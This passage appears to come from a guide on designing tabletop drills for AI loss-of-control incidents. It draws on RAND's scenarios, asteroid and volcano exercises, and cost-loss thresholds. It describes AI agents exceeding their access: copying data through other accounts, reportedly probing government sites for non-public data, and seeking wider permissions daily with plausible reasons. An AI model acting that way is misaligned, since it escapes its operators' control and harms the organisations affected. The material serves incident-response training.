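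#### Splitting the clues

OpenAI and Hugging Face each had evidence that the other needed, and the same was true of different teams inside OpenAI. To reproduce this, the facilitator can split the clues among separate teams and let them decide whether to talk to each other. If everyone sat at a single table, they would pool the clues automatically.

Suppose three teams each receive one clue that is six times as likely in a serious incident as in a harmless one. From prior odds of 1 to 199, a single clue raises the probability of a serious incident to only 3%, so each team could reasonably close its report. But if the clues are independent, all three together multiply the odds by 216 and raise the probability to 52%, which the organisation misses if no team shares its clue. This teaches players to tell other teams about odd reports they have decided not to pursue.

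A second version adds another organisation. The AI developer's staff call the cloud provider to ask whether a recent problem has affected their data, as OpenAI called Hugging Face. The facilitator then watches whether anyone on either side asks what the other has found.

#### Sessions with no incident

If every session contains an incident, players only have to guess which report describes it. The organisers could instead decide at random whether each of the 13 reports is real, giving each a one in 13 chance. About 35% of sessions would then contain no incident. These sessions differ from false alarms about AI agents, where players usually still have a criminal or a state to deal with.

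Executives will not want to spend an afternoon on an exercise in which nothing happens. The duty staff can run the early turns alone while the executives carry on with their work and stay reachable, joining only when somebody declares an incident. If the scenario includes an incident that the duty staff miss, the executives hear about it later from a customer or a journalist, as they might in real life. A quiet session then takes none of their time, and it still shows whether the duty staff declared an incident that did not exist.

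Some incidents may have no clear beginning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to develop through many small steps in most cases. A designer could write a scenario in which an agent asks for slightly wider permissions each day, always with a plausible reason, and see when the players object.

#### Moving the start date back

Investigators often find that an incident began earlier than they thought. As of 24 July, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction three days later and then corrected its statement of how long the attack had lasted.

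The length of OpenAI's delay in telling Hugging Face also depends on where the count starts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the intrusion, which gives about ten days. The delay was 23 days from the alert on 27 June and 55 days from the first sighting on 26 May. But not everything that came earlier belongs to the same incident. OpenAI found no evidence that its agents' use of Hugging Face accounts in May was connected to the attack in July.

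Accounts of how far an incident reached can also change. In September, Australia's deputy prime minister described the agent's contact with three other government websites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. According to the later timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those websites before it turned to Medicare.

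In the running example, the forensic team could report in the fourth turn that the small file transfer from the first turn involved the same account as the large ones, which moves the start of the intrusion back by ten days. The players must reopen a report they may have closed, ask whether the backups from those ten days are safe, and correct what they have told customers. They may also find that some of the logs no longer exist. A team that announced "the intrusion began on Tuesday" could have avoided the correction by writing "the earliest activity we have found so far was on Tuesday".

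Learning that the incident began earlier than players thought also gives them evidence about its cause, since ten days without obvious trouble fit a patient intruder better than a broken server. It helps to keep a timeline on the wall with separate columns for when each event happened and when the players learned of it, because otherwise people will remember the warning signs as clearer than they were.

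### Measuring how quickly players recognise an incident

The basic measure is how much scenario time passes before someone declares an incident. Declaring has to be a specific act, such as phoning the head of incident response, and not just a remark that something looks bad. The clock should start when the first useful clue reaches the players, because they can't recognise what nobody has shown them. Services Australia, for instance, is not to blame for the 83 days before the email. Evaluators can also time how long players take after that clue to confirm the incident and to tell everyone who needs to know. Services Australia took five days to do the first and nine to do the second.

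Evaluators need to count false declarations as well as measure speed, since a team that declares an incident at every report will always be fast. Suppose two teams each play ten sessions, six of which contain a real incident. One team takes a median of two hours to declare the real incidents and makes five false declarations, while the other takes nine hours and makes one. Which team is better depends on how much an hour's delay and a false alarm would each harm the organisation. If a team misses an incident completely, evaluators should record the time for that incident as longer than all the others, because leaving it out would make the team look faster than it was.

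## Adding adversaries and uncertain attribution

An adversary can deliberately add to the confusion that false alarms cause duty staff on an ordinary shift. She can plant evidence that points to somebody else. She can learn what triggers an alarm and stay just below it, for instance by copying 90 gigabytes at a time if the cloud provider investigates any transfer above 100. She can also set off alarms as decoys. If the duty staff have time for only three investigations per turn, three decoys will keep them busy while the real theft goes on. When the players block one account, she switches to another.

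All of this makes attribution harder, and in some crises the players cannot choose a response without it.

### When the response depends on the culprit

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, players face an attack that nobody can yet attribute. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months starting in spring 2025, using the two-turn "Day After" format and making small changes between runs.

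The first turn begins after a massive cyberattack on computer-controlled physical systems, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruptions across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. The players don't know who is responsible when they advise the president on how to respond and prevent another attack. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

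In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspect | What players wanted to do | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread | Essential partner |

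The United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing to help it lock down the world's networks. Wrongly blaming China might also rule out its help later, because a government that had just watched American forces mobilise would have little reason to trust a request for help a week later. The players' uncertainty about who had attacked was therefore a reason to wait, but their fear of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive and more disruptive measures.

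The four groups had 11 to 14 players each, 50 in all. Seventeen were current or former US officials, seven of them senior decision makers, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The last group was all officials, while nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts. Attribution was central in every run despite these differences, so the concern does not seem limited to one profession. However, the scenario offered military options against states that might be involved, which partly explains why the players found their options in conflict.

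The published results are themes that RAND's analysts drew from notes, and do not include how many players suspected each culprit or how confident they were. In a rolling-uncertainty drill, every player would estimate the probability that each suspect was responsible at the end of the first turn. In the second turn, players would receive a weaker assessment instead of confirmation, such as a 70% likelihood that AI agents are responsible. Confirming the culprit after one week makes the rest of the discussion easier to run, but it removes the uncertainty the players came to practise with.

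RAND planned further runs in which the players might be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly. These could be more informative than the original four, because comparing the two sets would show whether faster attribution changes what people decide or only makes them more comfortable with their decisions.

### Actions that suit every explanation

The players also looked for no-regret actions, steps worth taking whichever explanation proves true. They proposed strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

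A response that would work whoever caused the incident can still be a mistake if it does more harm than it prevents. Making a plan disrupts little, but isolating a data centre can cut off a hospital or a bank. The players asked for estimates of the economic damage from their own emergency measures, and doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown at all. They also wanted to know which systems it could switch off individually, but nobody could tell them.

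To check a proposed action, players can take the explanations one at a time and ask whether they would regret the action if that explanation turned out to be true. In the running example of the cloud provider, the answers might look like this:

| Action | Criminals | A state | AI agents | A fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the logs to a separate system | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Block the accounts that are moving the data | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful, as it stops the faulty program |
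| Ask the AI developer to pause its tests | A small cost to the developer | A small cost to the developer | Very useful | A small cost to the developer |
| Publicly blame the AI developer | Harmful | Harmful | Accurate, but it could wait | Harmful |

Copying the logs and blocking the accounts make sense under all four explanations. Asking for a pause comes close to meeting that standard, and the provider might reasonably do it anyway. Blaming the developer fails under three of the explanations and gains little under the fourth.

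When the scenario includes an adversary, the order of the actions matters too. An intruder who notices a blocked account may delete the logs, so the provider should first quietly copy the logs, then block all the accounts it knows about at the same time. A facilitator can teach this by asking after each decision what the intruder would have seen.

### When several explanations are true at once

Robot Insurgency assumes that one of its listed suspects is responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) uses a messier scenario, in which a Chinese information campaign exploits Americans' real grievances about AI, such as lost jobs and safety fears, and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played it in seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, again as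 the president's senior advisers.

Protest, foreign influence, computer intrusion and physical attack were hard to tell apart, and the players struggled to agree on who was responsible in time to make a useful decision. They also concluded that hostile messages worked because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. This limits the value of attribution, since proving that a foreign state spread a message doesn't address the distrust that made people receptive to it. State and local officials might be the first to face such a campaign, without clear communication with federal agencies.

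In a case like this, "protesters or China?" is a bad question, because the protests can be genuine even if China is amplifying them. The designers should split it into yes-or-no questions, as the volcanologists did with their event tree. Suppose there is an 80% chance that China is amplifying the protests. If it is, there is a 20% chance that it also ordered last night's arson at a data centre; if it isn't, the chance is 5%. The probability that China ordered the arson is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 17%. A player asked only whether China was "behind it" might answer 80% and recommend retaliating for the fire.

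Sometimes a named opponent is the better choice. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 war game in which US lawmakers weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. Naming the attacker saves time if the purpose is to debate retaliation or budgets, but it gives participants no practice in attribution.

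### False information in the 2022 asteroid exercise

In February 2022, US planners included false information in an asteroid exercise with more than 200 participants. NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 4* (2022) describes the scenario, in which astronomers discover an asteroid about six months before it explodes over Winston-Salem, North Carolina. In the first module, the facilitator told players that incorrect information about the asteroid was spreading on social media. After the impact, a man calling himself "National Expert T.X. Asteroid" claimed on national news that the explosion had spread toxic material from outer space and that people should expect symptoms like those of radiation exposure.

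The players never had to decide whether he was right. NASA's *Immediate Response and Transition to Recovery*, the slides for that module, listed his claim under the heading "Misinformation," with questions about how officials could get ahead of such false reports and whom the public would trust. Those are good questions for a communications exercise. In Scientific American's *NASA Asteroid Threat Practice Drill Shows We're Not Ready*, Angela Stickle, one of the designers, said her team wanted feedback on how to counteract misinformation.

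The players agreed that NASA should be the main public voice early on, though local people might later trust someone from their own community more. They recommended frequent updates on what officials know, what they don't know and when they will learn more. They also warned that officials who sound certain lose credibility when the facts change. According to August Vernon, the local emergency manager, players learned in one inject that 20% of people, which he put at about 200,000, would refuse to evacuate, some because they thought the asteroid was fake news.

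In a drill meant to practice judging evidence, the designers should remove the heading. T.X. Asteroid's claim would work well without a heading because the claim is close to something true. Participants discussed toxins that the blast and fires might leave in soil and water, and first responders worried about air quality, so an official who flatly denied any danger would also have been wrong. Players could receive the claim alongside incomplete air measurements and decide what to tell the public before the results arrive.

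The same exercise contained a better attribution problem, although it got less attention. In the second module, a fireball exploded over Japan, and the players discussed how long it would take to establish that the explosion was natural rather than hostile. NASA found that it did not publish its fireball data quickly enough to settle the question. An AI exercise could similarly include an unrelated power cut on the same evening as the intrusion.

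Designers who remove such headings need to keep the false material inside the exercise. In November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario accidentally reached air-defence units outside the headquarters it was meant for, and real aircraft took off before checks exposed the mistake in under six minutes. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* uses the case to warn that AI tools may drop the label marking exercise reports as fiction when they summarise them. Designers can print "EXERCISE" on every page, as on NASA's slides, so that players know the event is invented without learning which reports are false within the story.

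### How planted evidence weakens a clue

Suppose the players think there is a 15% chance that AI agents are responsible for the data transfers, as they should after the developer's denial in the running example. They then receive a forensic report linking the transfers to the developer's test system. For simplicity, assume that such a report would appear in 90% of cases in which the agents are responsible and 5% of other cases. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, which raises the probability from 15% to 76%.

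Now suppose there is a 30% chance that an adversary would plant these traces whether or not AI agents were responsible. Out of 1,000 such events, AI agents are responsible for 150, and the report appears in about 140 of those, counting both planted and genuine traces. In the other 850 events, an adversary plants the traces in 255, and about 30 of the remaining 595 produce a false match by chance. The report therefore appears in about 425 events, and AI agents are responsible for about 140 of them, or 33%.

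In general, if q is the probability of planting, the likelihood ratio becomes:

(q + (1 − q) × 0.9) ÷ (q + (1 − q) × 0.05)

| Chance of planting | Likelihood ratio | A 15% prior rises to |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 76% |
| 5% | 9.3 | 62% |
| 10% | 6.3 | 53% |
| 30% | 2.8 | 33% |

Even a small chance that traces were planted greatly weakens the evidence, because accidental matches are so rare. At 5%, planted traces are already about as common as accidental matches, and the ratio falls by almost half. Better forensic work cannot fix this, because the ratio can never exceed 1/q, where q is the chance of planting. If that chance is 30%, even a flawless comparison has a ratio of at most 3.3 and raises the probability only to 37%.

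#### Finding a source the adversary cannot reach

A second report helps much more if the adversary could not have planted it. If the adversary who planted the first set of traces would have planted the second as well, two matching reports raise the probability only to 34%, compared with 33% for one. If the second report is just as accurate but comes from a source the adversary could not have tampered with, the probability rises to 90%. Players tend to count matching reports, but they should check whether one party could have written them all. Eurasia Review gives a related example in which three AI assistants in turn summarise, brief and act on one invented missile strike. An officer who receives all three products sees them agree, although they all come from one source.

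#### Estimating the chance of planting

The designer should give a basis for the 30% figure. It can be broken into the chance that an adversary had a copy of the developer's tools, say 60%, and the chance that she would then use them to frame the developer, say 50%. Players can look for evidence on each part. If a later inject shows that hardly anyone outside the developer could have had the tools, the chance of access might drop to 10%. The chance of planting then drops to 5%, and the same forensic report now supports a probability of 62%, so the players have learned about the culprit by investigating the evidence itself.

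The chance that evidence was planted also depends on who caused the incident. Criminals might not care who gets the blame, and a fault has no culprit who could plant evidence to frame someone else, so the designers should estimate this chance separately for each explanation.

An adversary can also remove evidence. If AI agents would delete their traces half the time, finding no match should lower the estimated probability that they were responsible from 15% to only 9%, rather than 2%.

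Once players know that an adversary may plant traces, they may explain away any clue they dislike. This is harder if, before the forensic result arrives, they have to estimate the chance that the traces were planted. As with false alarms, designers who tell players that this chance is 30% should have an adversary plant the traces in about 30% of the drills.

### A scripted adversary or a live red team

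The simplest adversary follows a script. The designers decide in advance what the adversary does in each turn, often by copying a real group. John Higginson of the security company Palo Alto Networks builds scenarios from the methods of attackers who are active in a client's region and sector, according to Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*. Because every team faces the same opponent, evaluators can compare teams, and they can calculate the benchmark probabilities before the exercise. But a fixed script doesn't account for the players' moves, so unless the facilitator improvises, the intruder will keep using an account in the third turn even if the players blocked it in the second.

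A script also preserves its writers' beliefs about the enemy. In the 1990s, RAND imagined devastating cyberattacks by Iran. Lawson (2026) points out in *The Day After 2* that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses in the present war. One war does not prove that the scenario was unreasonable, but a team that had practiced only against that version of Iran would have prepared for the wrong opponent.

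A red team is a group that plays the adversary and responds to what the players do. NATO used one in Cyber Coalition, a seven-day exercise for about 1,800 people that ended in early December 2026. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) describes the Irish participants, who defended digital copies of their country's power grid and military networks against NATO hackers playing an unnamed enemy. One of the two Irish teams lost control for 10 or 15 minutes before recovering. The organisers also supplied a stream of alarming headlines and misinformation. NATO and national planners wrote broad storylines, and each country fitted them to its own systems.

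Cyber Coalition used working computer systems, where the software determines whether an attack succeeds. In a tabletop exercise, a neutral controller must decide, preferably from a written record of who did what and when. For example, the red team may say it has deleted the logs, while the players say they had already copied them.

A live red team makes an exercise more realistic but much harder to repeat. If one team of players faces a red-team member who hides for three turns and another faces one who panics after the first, the two teams see different evidence, and their final estimates can't be compared fairly. The designers also have to work out new likelihoods during the session, since a missing log file is weaker evidence of innocence when the opponent has been deleting files.

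#### How a red team can cheat without meaning to

A red team that has read the ground truth, as the US guidance from 2005 allows, can win with knowledge that no real adversary would have. It knows that the forensic team will examine a certain server in the fourth turn, so it leaves that server alone or plants traces there. It also knows which transfers will trigger an alarm and that the head of security will be on a plane. The players then lose because the red team knew the script, and may conclude that their defences are worse than they are.

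The red team should receive only what its character could know, such as the accounts it controls and the effects it can observe. It should write down each move with a reason, for example "our account stopped working, so we are switching to another". If the reason depends on something the character could not have seen, the controller rejects the move. The red team may learn more during play. For example, if the players discuss their plans on a chat system that the intruder has already broken into, the controller can give the red team a copy of the messages.

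Red team members need to act on the motives of the adversary they are playing. For example, criminals who want money may leave once a theft becomes too risky, even if a competitive red team would rather stay and win.

#### A script with two versions

For a small organisation, a branching script is a good compromise. The designers write two versions of each inject after the first, one for an intruder who thinks she is hidden and one for an intruder who knows she has been noticed. A drill with five turns therefore needs nine injects. If the script never switches back to the first version once she knows, there are only five possible paths, because she either finds out after one of the first four turns or never does. The designers can calculate benchmark probabilities for all five in advance.

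In a branching script, the adversary reacts to the players' most important choice, whether to act openly or watch quietly, and teams that follow the same path can still be compared. But the adversary cannot do anything the designers did not anticipate. An organisation that can run several exercises could use the script to train judgement, then hold one session with a live red team to discover what the script left out.

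### AI agents with no known motive

A red team can usually imagine what criminals or a state want. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, the players faced AI agents that did not communicate. They wanted an analysis of the agents' intentions, a way to talk to them and rules of engagement for a threat that the United States had never faced. They also wanted to counterattack, with suggestions ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using weapons that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely.

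Deterrence and bargaining, the usual tools of a crisis meeting, may not work on such an opponent. Deterrence requires an adversary who values something the defender can threaten, understands the threat and believes that holding back will avert it. Bargaining requires a way to communicate, something to offer and somebody who can keep a promise. If thousands of copies of an agent are acting separately, one copy's agreement may not bind the others. These tools might still work in some cases. An agent that needs computing power might respond to the prospect of losing it, for example, but nobody has the experience to say how likely that is.

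Deterrence still matters for adversaries other than the AI agents. In the RAND runs, players worried that China or another state might exploit the chaos and asked for ways to deter this, but they also wanted a back channel to Beijing to discuss the agents. An exercise with uncontrolled AI agents may therefore need a second adversary, such as a state, played by a person.

The designers should always know the agents' motive, even if the players don't. If the hidden truth doesn't specify it, the facilitator will tend to have the agents do whatever is most dramatic. In the running example, the agents are collecting data to finish a task, as part of a test. The designers should also record what would count as finishing, what the agents can observe, what they do when something blocks them, whether the copies share information, and how they react to a message from a human.

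With these rules, players can use the agents' behaviour as evidence to distinguish them from criminals. Suppose the intruders copy technical documents but ignore a folder of credit card numbers. If such agents would do this in 70% of cases and criminals in 10%, the odds that the intruders are agents rather than criminals rise sevenfold. Players can also make progress without knowing the motive, by cutting off the accounts, computing power and network connections that any task would need. If someone proposes stopping the agents by giving them the data they want, the controller can look up whether that would work.

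People who play AI agents easily give them human feelings, such as fear of being shut down or anger at the responders. Asking players to name the part of the task that each move serves can help prevent this. An agent could also take hundreds of actions while a red team discusses one, so the team can write standing instructions, such as "if an account fails, try the next one on the list", for the controller to apply throughout the turn.

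An AI model could also play the part. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that NATO's cyber defence centre used AI agents in Crossed Swords, its exercise in offensive operations. The planners of another exercise, Cyber Coalition, kept AI out because of security and ethical concerns. The security risk is smaller in a tabletop exercise if the model has no tools and can only describe what it would do. Its answers could still vary between sessions, and a model that plays a runaway agent convincingly may only be repeating stories about runaway agents. The controller should therefore hold it to the same written rules as a human player.

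## Setting decision points and thresholds for action

A player who has considered that the traces may be planted and estimated a 33% chance that AI agents are responsible still has to decide whether to disconnect anything. Each turn of a drill should end with a choice: act now, wait for the next update, or spend resources on getting more information. If the facilitator doesn't ask for a choice, the group may spend the turn discussing the evidence and end up waiting without anyone having decided to.

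A team that chooses to wait should write down what it is waiting for, when the answer will arrive and which answer would make it act. The space agencies did much the same when they put off their decision on asteroid 2024 YR4 until the end of April. If OpenAI's on-call staff had written down what would change their minds when they advised on 27 June that the test could continue, the discovery on 5 July might have been harder to treat as an ordinary security flaw.

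Gathering information in the drill should also take up duty analysts' time or require downtime for a server that the forensic team wants to examine. If players can order every test without such limits, they never have to consider whether the result would change their decision.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose an action costs C and would avoid a loss of L if the threat is real. Acting costs C for certain. Doing nothing costs L if the threat is real and nothing if it isn't, which averages p × L, where p is the probability of the threat. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

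p > C ÷ L

In the running example, isolating the cloud provider's data centre might cost $40 million in lost business and compensation. Assume that blocking the accounts would stop criminals, a state or a faulty program, but that AI agents could carry on through other accounts. If AI agents are responsible, isolation would prevent a loss of $400 million, so the threshold for isolating is a 10% probability (40/400) that they are.

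At the start, there is a 5% chance that AI agents are responsible. Leaving the data centre connected costs $20 million on average, less than the $40 million cost of isolating it. The first inject, about activity at machine speed, raises the probability to 15% and the average loss to $60 million. The players should now isolate the data centre, even though there is an 85% chance that AI agents are not responsible.

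Many actions help under several explanations. For these, the players should add up the savings, weighting each by the probability of its explanation. If isolation would also save $100 million when a state is responsible, the average saving at the start is 0.05 × 400 + 0.3 × 100, or $50 million. That exceeds the cost, so the players should isolate the data centre before the first inject, even though they do not know which of the two they face. Isolation is not quite a no-regret action, because the players may well regret it if the cause is a fault, but it is still the better bet.

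### How Vesuvius got a threshold of 10%

Marzocchi and Woo (2007), in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, combined the cost-loss rule with the volcanologists' event tree and applied it to Vesuvius during the MESIMEX exercise. Officials had usually made such decisions subjectively, with little numerical help. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, set out the calculation, which follows earlier work by Woo (2008) and needs three estimates:

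| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Economic loss per evacuee | €8,000 | About three months of Italian GDP per person |
| Value of saving one life | €800,000 | A government offer to families near the volcano |
| Share of the people at risk whom the evacuation would save | 10% | Simulated flows of hot gas and ash, less the people who fail to leave |

Evacuating 100 people costs €800,000 and, if the volcano erupts, saves ten lives, worth €8 million in total. The threshold for evacuating is therefore a 10% probability of eruption, regardless of the size of the population.

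The value of a life is the least secure of the three. The authorities offered families €30,000 to move away permanently, or about €8,600 per person. Marzocchi and Woo estimated that a long-term resident had about a 1% chance of dying in an eruption. They inferred that the authorities would pay roughly €860,000 to save a life, and rounded that figure down. But the offer may only reflect what was in the budget, and the 1% is based on three large eruptions in 2,000 years. If a life were valued at €4 million, the threshold would be 2%. Marzocchi and Woo present their figures as a first illustration, which the civil protection authorities might have to revise substantially.

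Even a rough threshold can correct a common bias. Both MESIMEX and the Auckland exercise confirmed that some volcanologists prefer to call for an evacuation only when an eruption is reasonably likely. A scientist who calls for one when the probability is 10% will usually have raised a false alarm, which hurts her reputation. Someone who lives below the crater may find even a 5% chance intolerable. The cost-loss rule accounts for the resident's risk but not for the damage that a false alarm does to public trust. Marzocchi and Woo hope that education can limit this damage. Nine out of ten evacuations called at exactly 10% would be unnecessary, and the public would need to be told this well before the first one.

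Executives also need to be warned that isolating the data centre at a 15% probability is a good decision, even though it will look like a mistake most of the time.

### When it pays to wait

So far the players have had to choose between acting now and never acting. Now suppose the forensic team promises a decisive test by tomorrow. If the players wait and AI agents turn out not to be responsible, they pay nothing. If the agents are responsible, the players isolate the data centre a day late and pay the $40 million plus whatever damage the delay caused. Calling that damage D, waiting costs p × (40 + D) on average, and acting now is cheaper when

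p > 40 ÷ (40 + D)

If a day's delay costs $50 million when the threat is real, the threshold is 40/90, or 44%. If it costs $300 million, the threshold is 40/340, or 12%. The table gives the average costs after the first inject, in millions of dollars.

| With AI agents at 15% | A day costs 50 | A day costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate now | 40 | 40 |
| Wait, then isolate if the test is positive | 13.5 | 51 |
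| Never isolate | 60 | 60 |
| Threshold for isolating now | 44% | 12% |

The players should wait if the delay is the less harmful one, even if the probability then rises to 29%, but they should isolate at once if it is the more harmful one. The evidence is the same in both cases, so players cannot decide what to do from a benchmark probability alone.

The formula reduces to the simple rule when waiting achieves nothing. If a day's delay cost $360 million, isolating tomorrow would save only as much as it costs, and the formula would give 40/400, the original 10%.

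Paying for information can be better than either acting immediately or waiting. Suppose an outside laboratory would charge $10 million to finish the test within hours, reducing the damage caused by the delay from $300 million to $50 million. The average cost would then be $23.5 million ($13.5 million plus the $10 million fee), compared with $40 million for isolating now. Without that offer, players could choose only between an expensive shutdown and a dangerous wait. A good drill includes such an offer in some turns at a fair price and in others at a price that is too high.

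Civil protection officials face the same choice between acting and waiting when the eruption probability is above the threshold but a new bulletin is due tomorrow. Marzocchi and Woo compare the odds that the threat will fall with the extra share of people who would not get out if the evacuation started later. With even odds and a cost-loss ratio of 10%, officials should start at once if the delay would leave more than an extra 10% of the population behind. Blocked roads around Naples could easily leave that many behind, so Marzocchi and Woo would usually evacuate people, especially the sick and the elderly, as soon as the probability passes the threshold.

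Their rule is rough. It treats any rise in the probability as if an eruption were certain, and any fall as if the evacuation had been unnecessary, even though a fall from 40% to 30% would still leave the probability far above 10%. But the rule depends only on whether the threat is likely to fall and how many people would be stuck, and officials can judge both quickly.

### Imperfect tests and permanent actions

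Few tests are decisive. Suppose the forensic test detects AI agents in 90% of the cases where they are responsible and wrongly implicates them in 4% of other cases. When it misses them, nobody isolates the data centre and the full loss of $400 million follows. If a day's delay costs $50 million, the threshold for acting now falls from 44% with a decisive test to 32% with this one. If the test detects only 70% of real cases, the threshold falls to 21%, because a less reliable test gives less reason to wait.

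Before waiting for a test, players should ask whether any result would change their decision. If the agents would delete their traces half the time, a negative result is much weaker evidence. A player who starts at 20% would still be at about 13% after the test found no match. That is above the 10% threshold, so she would isolate the data centre whatever the result, and might as well do it today. The forensic report may still be useful later for a lawsuit or an apology, but it is no reason to delay the isolation.

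The calculation also assumed that isolation costs $40 million even if the test clears the agents the next morning. Often the players can reverse their decision. If the first day of isolation costs $10 million and they can reconnect everything after a negative result, only that $10 million is at risk. The threshold for acting before a decisive test becomes

wasted cost ÷ (wasted cost + damage from the delay)

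or 10/60, about 17%, when a day's delay costs $50 million. When it costs $300 million, the threshold is only 3%, and the players should isolate at the start.

An action that nobody can undo has a much higher threshold. Suppose that isolation is impossible and the only way to stop the agents is to wipe the servers, which destroys customers' data and costs $240 million. With no test on the way, the threshold for wiping them is 60%. With a decisive test due tomorrow and a delay that costs $50 million, it rises to 240/290, or 83%. The players may never reach either threshold. When there is a 30% chance of planted traces, even a flawless forensic comparison can raise a 15% estimate only to 37%. The designers should check that the scripted evidence can raise the players' estimate to every threshold in the plan, because the plan effectively bans any action whose threshold they can't reach.

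Waiting can also cause permanent harm. Once the agents have copied a customer's files to a server abroad, nobody can undo the leak. A player who says "let's not do anything we can't undo" has to consider the harm from waiting too.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes between circuit breakers and escalation. Circuit breakers are automatic, prepared in advance and quick to reset. They suit accidents in which AI systems interact too fast or too closely, because breaking the connection stops the problem. Escalation suits an adversary that adapts, and responders keep each step in place until they are confident that they have contained the adversary.

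The distinction is sound, but responders can't use it to choose their first action if they don't know the cause. They can still start with a breaker, since a brief, reversible disconnection wastes little if they are wrong. If an intruder then starts looking for a way around the breaker, they can extend the disconnection.

The threshold for reconnecting therefore needs separate thought. In the running example, the probability of AI agents rises to 29% and then falls back to 15% after the developer's denial. A team that used 20% as the threshold for both isolating and reconnecting the data centre would reconnect it just before the forensic match. Under the practices that the US agencies published in October 2026, companies start or resume training and evaluation only when their leadership is satisfied, according to National Law Review. This puts the burden on whoever wants to switch the system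 back on. In a drill, the facilitator can ask the team to write its conditions for reconnecting when it disconnects, before customers start complaining.

### Slow drills and fast incidents

If a day's delay costs only $1 million, the threshold for acting before a decisive test is 98%, and waiting is nearly always right. Most asteroid exercises are like this because the impact is many years away.

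Players who practise only on slow hazards may come to treat waiting as the mature response to every alarm. In a fast incident, this habit gets more expensive as the evidence gets stronger. If a day's delay in a real incident costs $300 million, waiting at a 15% probability that the incident is real costs the provider $11 million more on average than isolating at once. At 29%, it costs about $59 million more. A team trained only on fast attacks makes the opposite mistake and isolates the data centre at 15% even when a day's delay would cost $50 million. It pays $40 million, when a short wait would have cost $13.5 million on average.

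One remedy is to play the same injects twice, in a slow version where delay does less harm and a fast version where it does more. The players' decisions should change between versions, but their probability estimates should stay the same. A player who puts the probability that AI agents caused the incident at 15% in the slow version and 40% in the fast one has let the stakes affect her reading of the evidence.

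Marzocchi and Woo describe how the probability of an eruption might climb gradually, in a few large steps, or in a rush during the last few days. With the same threshold, a gradual rise can give officials far more notice than a late rush, and an evacuation that takes four days can't be finished with two days' warning. The designers should therefore vary the speed of the rise between drills. In some drills, the players should choose an action at the right threshold but find that it takes longer than the time they have left, so that they prepare earlier next time. Preparation takes few resources, so it has a low threshold of its own. Around a volcano, it might mean reserving buses and putting the emergency services on alert. At the cloud provider, an engineer could draft the customer notice and check that the isolation switch works.

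### Three governments without a threshold

The thresholds above assume that players know what they are deciding, but senior officials in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France spent much of their time on a more basic question. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one exercise in each country, developed by RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute. Each exercise used RAND's two-turn "Day After" format, with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members.

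In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competing model appears with equal capabilities and few safety constraints. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, so the government can no longer limit the attacks through FlowGPT's developer.

In all three sessions, players debated when such attacks stop being a routine operational problem and become a national crisis. The scenario makes this hard to decide. Countries deal with cyberattacks every day, so a crisis differs from routine in pace and scale, and the agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was. The players could not test FlowGPT independently and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. They also had a political reason to call the problem routine. The state had funded the developer,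 so acting against it meant admitting a failure of governance and damaging a strategic asset.

The officials wanted escalation thresholds agreed beforehand, because without them they argued about what they faced instead of responding. Ministers can also set a threshold more honestly before anyone knows which company will cross it. Somani and colleagues found that the lack of agreed thresholds for loss of control extends beyond Europe. RAND's Societal Warfare report recommends clear escalation strategies.

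These exercises are good evidence that the lack of a threshold slows groups down, because this happened in three governments with different institutions. They are weaker evidence that a threshold would have improved the response, since no group had one. RAND could test this cheaply by giving some future groups a one-page list of triggers and comparing how quickly and how well they respond.

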